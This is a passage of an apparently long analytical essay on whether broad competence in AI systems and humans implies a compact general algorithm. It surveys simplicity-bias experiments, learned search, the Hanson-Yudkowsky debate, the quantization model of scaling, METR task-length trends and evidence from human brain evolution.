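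Richens and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, that training on some simple tasks could in principle give an agent the information it needs for all the others. This is because an accurate world model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. The agent would also need a way to turn the model into plans. A short planner that did this for every goal would be a strong candidate for a compact general algorithm, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has one.

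### Whether training prefers simple functions

If we can't infer from a learner's performance that its mechanism is simple, we might be able to infer it from how training works. If training is strongly biased toward simple solutions, a learner that succeeds has probably found one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for this preference in networks small enough that their possible behaviours can be counted. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so a network's complete behaviour, which they call its function, is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 128 answers. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they estimated each function's complexity *K* from how much a standard kind of compression could shorten its string.

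Before any training, they filled networks with random weights 100 million times and recorded the function each one computed. The probability of any particular function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random from all the possible functions would almost certainly be complex.

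They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 settings until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half but disagree about the rest, which is the problem Goodman's riddle describes. A learner that chose among these functions at random did no better than guessing on the test half. The networks did far better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

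This could be a coincidence, so Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by starting networks of this type from larger random weights. Those networks did much worse on simple targets. The simplest functions were still some 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but that wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. Even a slightly weaker preference makes a large difference. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9*K*) instead of 2^(−*K*), functions with 100 extra bits of complexity would be about a thousand times as likely *in total* as the simpler ones.

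The experiment is good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise, because the researchers altered the preference and performance changed with it. They found a similar pattern on two standard image datasets, using a different measure of complexity. Most of the preference seems to come from how weights map to functions, since gradient descent produced simple and complex functions in about the same proportions as random weights that happened to fit the training data.

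But Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's answers. A network that outputs yes for every input computes the simplest possible function, yet in their experiment it would still have had more than ten thousand weights. The fifth step in the argument from broad competence is that search finds simple *mechanisms*. A simple function doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, because a hundred separate routines can together compute a simple function.

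The tests also drew on the same 128 settings as the training, so they don't show what happens under a distribution shift. The networks were tiny, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other preferences that the training method introduces.

A preference for simplicity can even cause failures. In the seven-input experiment, the networks with the stronger preference typically settled on a function simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should expect this with hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest AI researchers, and engineers have puzzled over them for decades, so a trivial solution, such as "it has spots, so it's a leopard", is probably a shortcut that works only in familiar conditions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt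 Occam's razor* (2023), the preprint of their paper, Mingard and colleagues accept that such concerns may be justified, but call them mainly second-order effects. That answer is reasonable for their purpose, which is to explain why large networks generalise at all, but it is less help in judging whether a network's success will extend to problems very different from those it was trained on.

### Networks that learn too many features

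Training can also fail to be simple in the sense that Aaronson and colleagues' theorem requires. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Feature Contamination* that networks learn irrelevant features even when those features are uncorrelated with the right answer.

Suppose a unit in a network responds mostly to photographs of cats. Each time it responds, gradient descent strengthens its connections to whatever helped activate it, including the grass in the background. Dogs appear on grass just as often, but the unit rarely responds to them, so their photographs do little to cancel the change. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model of a two-layer network, even when training penalizes large weights. In their model, the background doesn't harm performance until it changes, and then the network fails. Purely linear networks don't have this problem.

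They also trained "student" networks to copy the internal representations of "teachers" such as CLIP, an image model that handles unfamiliar kinds of picture unusually well. The students did about as well as the teachers on familiar kinds of picture, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. So even when a solution that generalises well exists and a network is trained directly to copy it, the network may learn something that matches it only on the training distribution.

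This doesn't contradict Mingard and colleagues' findings, because a function can be easy to compress and still depend on the grass. But it does mean that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the few-features condition, so the condition is an extra assumption about the learner.

### Search as a short way to write a long policy

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions and the task requires complicated behaviour, training may produce a mechanism that *searches*, meaning it considers possible actions or plans and picks those that score well by some standard. Such a mechanism can be compact because instructions for searching can be much shorter than a list of everything the search would find.

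Their example is a learner that has to find its way through one long maze. A maze with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes up to 10,000 bits to memorise, but a general method for finding a path through any maze fits into a short program. If the pressure towards short programs is strong enough, training on a single maze could therefore produce a program that solves all of them. This is the best argument in the literature for inferring a compact general algorithm from broad competence, because it explains how compactness could lead from narrow training to broad ability.

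Varied tasks strengthen the case. Suppose there are *N* situations and each needs its own policy. Training has a budget of *P* bits of selection, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. Building a mechanism that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the budget, and training has to spread the rest over all *N* situations. The total selection behind the behaviour in each situation is then

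(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose each bit of learned search takes ten bits to build. With 5 situations, building it removes two bits of tuning from each and adds one bit of search, a net loss. With 100 situations, it removes a tenth of a bit from each and adds one, a net gain. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful seems to be that every situation needs a completely separate policy, because broadly useful tools would let training improve performance in several situations at once.

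They also give several reasons why training might not produce search. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it can reach a search algorithm only if performance keeps rising along the way, and half a search algorithm may be useless. Search also takes time, so a network that must answer after a fixed number of steps may do better with rules of thumb learned in training. A few such rules are enough for noughts and crosses. Search is more practical when a model can store intermediate results, which it can do by writing out its working before it answers.

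An algorithm's length also depends on whether it is written as a program or a circuit. A program can use a loop to run the same few lines a million times, but a circuit without loops needs a separate copy of those operations for each repetition. A search algorithm that is short as a program may therefore require a large circuit. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit for a task never performs search, though they call this speculative. A single pass through an ordinary network is closer to a circuit than to a program with loops, so the maze example gives weaker support to the expectation that gradient descent will find the short program.

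The maze-solver's program is also short only because it can look at the maze. If it had to find the exit in the dark, it would need to remember the walls, and its description would grow with the maze. A learner that plans in the real world is mostly in that position, because it can't see the results of its actions in advance and has to predict them from what it knows. Its search procedure might fit on a page, while its world model takes up nearly all the rest of its description. The maze-solver would still only solve mazes. Chess and Go both reward looking ahead through possible moves, but a program also has to judge which positions are good, and that judgement is different for each game.

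## The rival account of many broadly useful innovations

Perhaps most broad competence is like skill at both chess and Go, which consists mostly of separate abilities with only a small search procedure in common. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, has developed the idea furthest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He added that organisms and industries improve through lots of little things, though academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple essences.

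### Spare enzymes and spare gates

Hanson's argument starts with single-celled organisms. Each has to make all its materials from whatever food is around, using enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Some can live in a much wider range of environments than others, and Hanson thinks this is mainly because they have a larger library of enzymes. They use extra resources to make many more enzymes than they need in any one place, so when the food changes, they often already have a chain of reactions that can use the new food.

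He uses a toy electronic circuit to explain why spare parts also help evolution. The circuit has four input wires, four output wires and 16 logic gates between them, each of which combines two signals into one. A mutation changes the type of a gate or moves a wire. Evolution easily finds new functions for a circuit with 16 gates, but not for one with four. Almost any change to the smaller circuit does damage, because it has no spare gates. The larger circuit can do the same job with many different wirings, so mutations can rearrange its idle gates without breaking anything, until one more change produces a new function.

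(The description that Hanson quotes also says that four gates are enough for every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. That can't be right, because there are 16¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, such mappings and fewer than 10¹⁵ ways to choose and wire four gates. His argument only needs the extra gates to make the search easier.)

Evolution doesn't always keep spare parts, and people don't have extra bones waiting for a new use. But Hanson suggests that the human brain resembles the enzyme library, with a very large set of mental modules that can connect in many ways, plus simple methods for searching the combinations. He points out that young brains start with dense connections and prune them, that a practised task activates less of the brain, and that people often recover abilities after brain damage by using other parts of the brain.

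This is only weak evidence for a toolbox specifically. A brain made of many copies of one learning circuit would also recover by retraining the undamaged copies, and the ferrets whose hearing area learned to handle signals from the eyes fit that account at least as well. One of Hanson's forecasts would be a better test. He expects that if someone could copy a worker's brain into a computer, they could delete 50% to 90% of the copy for many jobs. The parts needed for accounting and for surgery should be rather different if the toolbox account is right, but largely the same if most competence comes from a compact general algorithm.

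### How a toolbox produces skills that nothing rewarded

Suppose a brain has 50 tools and can use any four in a row, with repeats allowed, giving 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible sequences. If one in 10,000 is useful, the brain has 625 potential skills. Natural selection could preserve all 50 tools by favoring only 13 of these skills, since 13 sequences of four are enough to include every tool. The brain would then have the other 612 potential skills without selection having favored them.

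A 51st tool raises the total to 6,765,201 sequences, about 515,000 more. At the same rate of one in 10,000, the new tool adds about 52 skills, though selection may have favoured it for just one of them. The toolbox account is therefore consistent with rocketry being a by-product of something older, and it doesn't require that to be a single mechanism.

### Finding the right sequence

Trying all 6.25 million sequences at one a minute, day and night, would take nearly 12 years. People who face an unfamiliar problem usually find a suitable sequence much faster, so something must guide their choice. If the same short procedure guides it in cookery, law and engineering, then the composer that works with these tools is the compact general algorithm after all.

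Hanson answers that with a big enough toolbox, many different combinations will work for almost any task, so simple search is enough. Simple search can work. At one attempt per minute, random trial takes about a week on average (10,000 attempts) if 625 of the sequences would work for a given task, but about six years if only one would.

The speed of the search therefore depends on the share of sequences that work, and a bigger toolbox doesn't automatically increase that share. Going from 50 tools to 100 multiplies the number of four-step sequences by 16, so the search gets slower unless the number of solutions grows as fast. With 50 tools there are about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 steps, too many to find a rare solution by luck. But if the learner can split the task into five stages of four steps, and can tell when each stage has gone right, it needs at most about 31 million attempts. Nearly all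 of the improvement comes from knowing where to split the task and how to recognise a successful stage.

A short method for splitting any task into stages would be a strong candidate for a compact general algorithm. But the splitting could depend on a collection of tools, such as building a rough version first or working backwards from the goal, each suited to only some problems. Other people can also supply the stages, as a master does for an apprentice.

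Hanson's answer therefore seems good enough for short tasks with many solutions, and for long ones where evolution or other people have already done most of the searching. It doesn't explain how one person could plan something long and new and get it mostly right the first time. Rockets aren't a clear example of that, because many people worked on them and many rockets exploded.

### Architecture against content

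Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated a different question, whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and later exchanges.

Hanson opened with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought a few key insights hadn't been enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and thought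 this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

By the time they debated in person, in 2011, the main issue was *architecture*, meaning the general design of a mind, against *content*, meaning the knowledge and particular skills it has accumulated. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's summary of that dispute, he lists his opponent's reasons for expecting powerful discoveries about architecture. One was that humans make systematic errors in reasoning, which suggests room for a better design. Another was that the invention of science brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that a mind has to trade accuracy for speed and cost, and that science needed more people in better communication, without any change to their brains. (He also offered culture as the explanation for our lead over chimpanzees.)

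Hanson's case rested partly on research into innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He also cited the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly because they knew little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, was a huge store of facts that people entered by hand. Hanson thought this approach was promising, but Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless.

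In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used one network where the previous version had used two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side, because the program got better after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that programmers have long had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at tasks in many fields. Software that does many jobs is still a complicated combination of tools, so he argued that one more general tool doesn't change much.

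Hanson was right that a program which plays only Go can't establish how a broad system works, and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. But its results are evidence against the idea that a field's content has to build up slowly across a large community. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human content by generating its own, which is easier in Go than in most of life because a computer can play out a game and determine who won. By the third day its weights contained a great deal of knowledge about Go, but we can't tell from its victories how compact that knowledge was.

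### Whose side language models are on

Readers who have since scored the debate disagree about who did better. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since the leading language models don't need a store of hand-entered facts. Hanson was closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's with the right program. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between projects. Most language models now use versions of one design, the Transformer.

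It is harder to judge who was right about the importance of content. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which looks like Hanson's "vast mental content". But they do so with a simple architecture, which seems to support Yudkowsky's side, and he has claimed that it does. He recalled telling Hanson about the missing Car Design Cortex, but one reader who searched the collected debate couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did predict in the debate that a small number of insights, perhaps ten and perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level.

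That prediction is about how many insights the *builders* need, not how many mechanisms the product contains. Natural selection produced livers, eyes and immune systems without any insights. A simple product can also require many insights. The method of long division fits on a page, but it relies on a way of writing numbers that took many centuries to develop. So even if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about the builders of language models, the models could still contain many separate mechanisms.

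Hanson made a similar unsupported inference in the other direction. He reasoned that if intelligence consists of many tools, people will have to collect them, which will be slow. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has been far faster than that forecast suggested. He may have been wrong that intelligence consists of many tools, or he may have been wrong that people would have to collect them, since gradient descent can accumulate thousands of skills in a single training run without anyone devising them.

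### The quantization model

If training accumulates skills in this way, there should be evidence of it in how models improve. As models get larger, their average prediction error, or *loss*, falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden steps.

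They propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most often needed quanta first. If we number the quanta in that order, the share of predictions that need quantum *k* is

*p*ₖ ∝ 1 / *k*^(α+1)

If α were 1, for example, the tenth quantum would come up a hundredth as often as the first.

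Now suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is *b* before the network has learned that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta pays the extra *b* − *a* only when a prediction needs one further down the list. Its average loss is

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) · Σ_{*k*>*n*} *p*ₖ ≈ *a* + constant · *n*^(−α)

The last step works because the area under the curve 1/*k*^(α+1) beyond *n* is 1/(α*n*^α). If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^(−α). If data is the limit instead, and each quantum needs a certain number of examples, rare quanta take much longer to reach that number. The excess loss then falls more slowly, as *D*^(−α/(α+1)) for *D* examples.

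Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem made of 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to predict whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each task fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and its average loss followed a smooth power law.

They had built that problem to fit the theory. For a more realistic test, they used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The loss of the first six models fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, but a seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. If the theory is right, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the excess loss, and halving it requires about 4,200 times as many quanta.

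To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which gradient descent would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that the sizes of the groups would fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

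The agreement is looser than it sounds, because α is the distance between the slope and −1. A slope of −1.24 makes α about 0.24, nearly three times the value from the loss curve, and doubling the number of quanta would then remove about 15% of the excess loss. Most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to these predictions using several quanta, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

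"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compares quanta to the mindless agents in Marvin Minsky's society of mind, so its model resembles the toolbox account. But the model has no mechanism for combining quanta to do something new. It explains how a network could get steadily better on its training distribution, while Hanson's account also has to explain success outside that distribution.

### What later tests found

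*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) breaks the loss down by example and by direction of change in the weights, and finds groups of examples on which a model improves suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), by contrast, networks gradually built up useful internal features that had little visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task. So even a skill that seems to appear all at once can have parts that the network learned at different times.

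According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls with a network's size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model with a formula in which size and data jointly limit the number of quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for treating skills as independent, when many skills build on others.

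Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add that missing structure. Their example is a network that has to compute *x*⁸. Learning this directly may be hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times. They derive an approximate rule for how long a network takes to learn a skill:

time ∝ difficulty, given the skills it already has / share of examples that need the skill

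In an artificial test with 64 separate tasks, the networks mostly learned the more common tasks earlier. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the drop in loss on a typical single task.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether networks learn reusable tools. Some tasks built on the answer to a simpler "parent" task, so a network could learn the parent and reuse it, or learn each larger task directly. When the larger tasks came up only 1.1 times as often as the parents, the network learned the parents first. When they came up five times as often, it mostly learned the larger tasks first, which suggests it was using shortcuts. Since the functions to learn were the same in both cases, whether a network learns reusable parts may depend on how often it is trained on those parts separately.

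Minniti and colleagues also trained a small Transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". A short Python program can do this perfectly, but the network had particular trouble with zeros in the middle of a number, as in 3002. They then trained a larger Transformer with extra guidance from a network built around the structure of such a program. Its accuracy on such numbers rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. So a compact procedure existed, and the network could get much closer to it than ordinary training had brought it. This is one small task with very little training data, and the theory hasn't yet been tested on large language models.

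### Smooth progress fits both accounts

Hanson sees steady progress as a reason to favour the account of many small innovations. He grants that AlphaGo was a "lump", but thinks it no larger than others in the history of computing. AI progress has remained fairly steady by some measures, though much faster than he expected. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours.

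A toolbox that keeps growing could produce such a trend, but so could a single mechanism that becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI does everything with one algorithm, which makes a ruinous mistake at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so the length it completes half the time is

*t* = ln 2 / λ

At a constant rate of 0.69 mistakes per hour, a model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task without a mistake. At 0.026 mistakes per hour, it has the same chance on a 27-hour task. If the mistake rate halves every 3.6 months, this task length doubles every 3.6 months. That doesn't require a new mechanism, because adding thousands of small skills that each prevent a few mistakes would produce the same curve.

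Smooth loss curves don't settle the question either. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* presents a model in which a power law can arise in two ways, depending on the data. A network may be learning discrete tasks one after another, as in the quantization model, or it may be fitting a single smooth function more and more closely.

METR's trend also compares models that different teams trained by different methods. Its smoothness partly reflects a steady supply of ideas, chips and money, so it is better evidence about how developers work than about what is inside any one model.

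Steady progress counts somewhat against Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, unless the threshold still lies ahead. But a defender of a compact algorithm needn't expect a jump, and Hanson allows that one could come from an unusually valuable tool or from the last of several tools that an important job requires.

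## Human evolution as evidence

The best-known jump in ability happened in our own ancestry. Natural selection rewarded a narrow set of tasks, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft. Chimpanzees have built neither, although their lineage separated from ours recently, their genome differs only a little from ours, and their brains follow the same plan. The argument is that, since so little changed, the change must have added or improved something that helps with nearly every task.

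The first part is the least exact, because our ancestors had to deal with one another as well as with lions and spears. The other four parts include figures.

### Six million years and about three times the neurons

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 220,000 to 250,000 generations. Chimpanzees have also been evolving since the split, so a living chimpanzee is only a rough guide to the ancestor we share.

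The claim that human and chimpanzee genomes differ by about 1% counts only single-letter differences, which affect about 1.2% of the letters in stretches that can be aligned. It leaves out DNA that one species has gained, lost or rearranged. Across the apes that Yoo and colleagues compared, these other differences affected 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes did, although part of that gap reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive stretches. They also listed several human-only genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. There is still no complete list of the changes that matter. One paper, *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification*, aligns 20 genome sequences, eight of them human, to identify fast-changing regions. This helps to separate differences between species from differences between people.

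The human brain has the six-layered cortex of a typical mammal and the large visual cortex of a typical primate, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The obvious difference is size, with humans usually said to have 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees an estimated 28 billion. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the human figure to a study of only four men's brains. A second study using the same method counted between 62 and 72 billion neurons in the brains of five elderly women. Goriely concludes that estimates of the human average run from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, that would give humans between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

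The difference in achievement is much larger. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reports that chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, the most of any non-human primate. Non-human primates know a few dozen calls, while a person knows the meanings of tens of thousands of words.

Most of the human achievements that impress us are recent. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 years, and the first person went into space in 1961. Comparing a chimpanzee with an astronaut therefore mixes a biological difference with a historical one, and only the biological difference needs an explanation in terms of brains.

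### What a small genetic difference limits

The size of the whole genome limits how much of a human mind can be inborn, and the difference between the two genomes sets a tighter limit on how much of it can be both inborn and new in humans.

A 1.2% difference across about 3.1 billion letters is about 37 million letters. If half of those changed on the human side, there were about 19 million human changes. Specifying which letter changed and what it changed to takes about 33 bits per change, so the full list would take about 77 megabytes. Most of these changes probably don't affect the brain. If one in a thousand does, those changes would still take about 77 kilobytes, several times the length of Karpathy's 200-line program for training a language model. Gained and duplicated DNA would add to the total.

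So the small genetic difference rules out a vast amount of new inborn knowledge, such as separate instincts for chemistry, law and engineering. It is easily large enough to encode a new compact algorithm, but also dozens of separate adjustments.

A small genetic change can have a large effect. Cantlon and Piantadosi explain that the number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many cells can produce them before birth and how long production lasts. If each of these cells divides in two at every round, going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion takes only about 1.6 extra rounds. A few changes to the timing could be enough, and none would have to contain instructions for thinking.

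Even if a small change turned an ape brain into a human one, what the two brains share may still be very complicated. A one-line edit can greatly improve a program that is a million lines long.

Finally, genes place no such limit on what a person learns. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people take in roughly 2,000 bits a day about word meanings alone between birth and adulthood. Over 18 years, that adds up to about 13 million bits.

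### One kind of cortex

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex performs much the same basic operation. Nearly everywhere, the cortex has similar layers, cell types and connections running from the surface down, arranged in narrow columns. On this view, the visual cortex handles sight because it receives signals from the eyes, and it would handle something else if it received other signals.

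The ferrets whose hearing area learned to handle signals from their eyes fit this proposal, and so do people who have been blind since early childhood. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. This activity seems to help them read, because magnetic pulses that disrupt the visual cortex cause them to make mistakes. One woman, blind from birth, lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, even though she could still feel the dots.

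Braille is only about 200 years old, so natural selection can't have prepared the visual cortex for it. The cases are therefore good evidence that one part of the cortex can learn a job usually done by another, but weaker evidence that every part learns in the same way. People who lose their sight as adults generally show less of this reorganisation. The cortex isn't perfectly uniform, since its layers vary in thickness and neurons are unusually dense in the visual cortex. Learning also depends on other parts of the brain, and the whole cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, or 16 billion of 86 billion by the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

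If Mountcastle was right, the cortex resembles Endress's many detectors built to one design. It would have a short description, and perhaps a short learning rule, but one patch of tissue would still handle grammar and another would handle faces.

### Losing faces and keeping sheep

Brain damage shows how separate mental abilities can become. Some people with damage towards the back of the brain, usually on the right, can no longer recognise faces, even those of their own family, but can still read and identify most objects. A patient known as C.K. had the opposite problem. He recognised faces normally but had great trouble with ordinary objects. His case is evidence against the explanation that faces are just harder to recognise than objects, so that any damage to a general recognition system would affect them first. Another man, W.J., took up sheep farming after he lost the ability to recognise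 people, and learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces.

No single recognition system with one level of damage could produce both C.K.'s pattern and its opposite, so at least part of the machinery for recognizing faces must be separate from the machinery for recognizing objects.

Practice can also make a brain region specialised, so a region that responds especially to faces doesn't show that evolution built it for that purpose. Literate adults have a region that responds especially to written words, in roughly the same place across people, and damage to it can destroy reading while leaving speech and writing intact. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so this region must have become specialised through practice. An adult brain could therefore contain many specialised regions even if the cortex began with one compact learning rule everywhere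 and that rule produced most of them.

### Mechanisms for problems that never came up before

Evolutionary psychologists have a theoretical reason to expect specialised mental mechanisms. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) summarises their argument that selection can shape a mechanism only for a problem that recurs over many generations, with recurring clues to its solution. On this view, a specialist *module* can exploit those clues quickly and without conscious thought, whereas a general problem-solver faces endless possible actions and has no built-in way to identify which problem to solve. Cosmides and Tooby wrote that general mechanisms are weak because "jacks of all trades are masters of none".

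Chiappe and MacDonald agree that a mind made only of general mechanisms couldn't have evolved, but they think motivation solves much of the problem. Hunger gives a child a goal without fixing how to reach it. The child can cry, copy someone who has found food, stumble on a new source or make a plan, and the hunger stops when one of these works. Selection can therefore favor any mechanism that finds food, however flexible it is.

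They also dispute that ancestral environments were stable. European pollen records show repeated swings between dense, wet forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, some of them within decades. If each generation meets some unfamiliar problem, selection can favour ways of dealing with unfamiliar problems in general, even if no particular problem recurs.

That seems a good answer to the claim that general mechanisms can't evolve, but it doesn't explain as well why humans in particular became so general, because chimpanzees and many other animals also lived through changing climates.

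Chiappe and MacDonald's best example also fits a toolbox. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens worked out, apparently without gradual trial and error, that they could pull the string up with the beak, hold it with a foot and pull again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. A raven that does this needs a composer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the composer is short or whether it would also help with a different kind of problem. Chiappe and MacDonald themselves describe several general mechanisms, including working memory, reasoning by analogy and simple forms of learning, which draw on information from specialist modules.

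### More neurons on the same plan

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. As *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises her work, primates fit more neurons into a given volume than many other mammals do, and humans may owe their abilities simply to having the most neurons.

Elephants only seem to contradict this. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the usual figure for a human, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, well short of the 16 billion in the human cortex.

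Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that humans differ from other primates mainly in *information capacity*, meaning how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They object to "silver bullet" theories, which explain human abilities by a single specialized adaptation, such as one for grammar or for inferring what other people think, because an adaptation for grammar wouldn't explain tools or mathematics. They also object to theories that propose many specialized adaptations, because anyone can add another adaptation to explain another ability.

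More capacity can produce what looks like a new kind of ability. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relationships, which means keeping four things in mind. An animal that can hold only three will fail completely, but may succeed if it gains room for a fourth. If so, analogy did not evolve as a separate faculty.

Several experiments support this account. Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can match relationships that other chimpanzees usually can't, perhaps because a token takes less room in memory than the relationship it represents. In another study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children learned all three. When taught sequences of symbols, people, including children, tended to treat the symbols as nested pairs, while macaques needed extra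 training to do so. Children with more working memory were more likely to treat the symbols this way.

Partial success by animals is weaker support than it appears, because almost any theory of gradual evolution predicts it. Results that link performance to a separate measure of memory, like those from the study of nested symbols, are more useful, because without such a measure someone could attribute every failure to limited capacity.

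The number of neurons also can't fully explain human cognition. The nine human brains in Goriely's comparison, all from people who had shown no cognitive impairment, had between 62 and 95 billion neurons. Part of that range may come from differences between the two laboratories, and Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences within a species. Still, about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee has is apparently enough for normal human thought. Human brains are also organised differently. According to *The prefrontal cortex*, working memory occupies most of the sides of the prefrontal cortex in rhesus monkeys but only the rear portion in humans, which leaves room for other functions.

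Even if the theory is right and humans needed no new algorithm, apes may not have had a compact one. Adding memory to a computer may make its spreadsheet, photo editor and games all run better, though they share little code. Extra brain capacity could likewise improve many mental tools at once. But the theory needs some mechanism in apes that could turn extra neurons into skill at tasks no ape had ever faced, and a general learning rule would do that more naturally than a fixed set of instincts.

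### Culture, and a test of children and apes

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes most of the difference to factors outside the individual brain. He argues that people draw on a shared "cultural brain" of information passed around communities and down the generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues the same and credits information sharing, rather than "innate brainpower", for vaccines and air travel.

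The most quoted experiment in favour of this view comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a working tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding what a person was trying to do. These are the approximate average scores.

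| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

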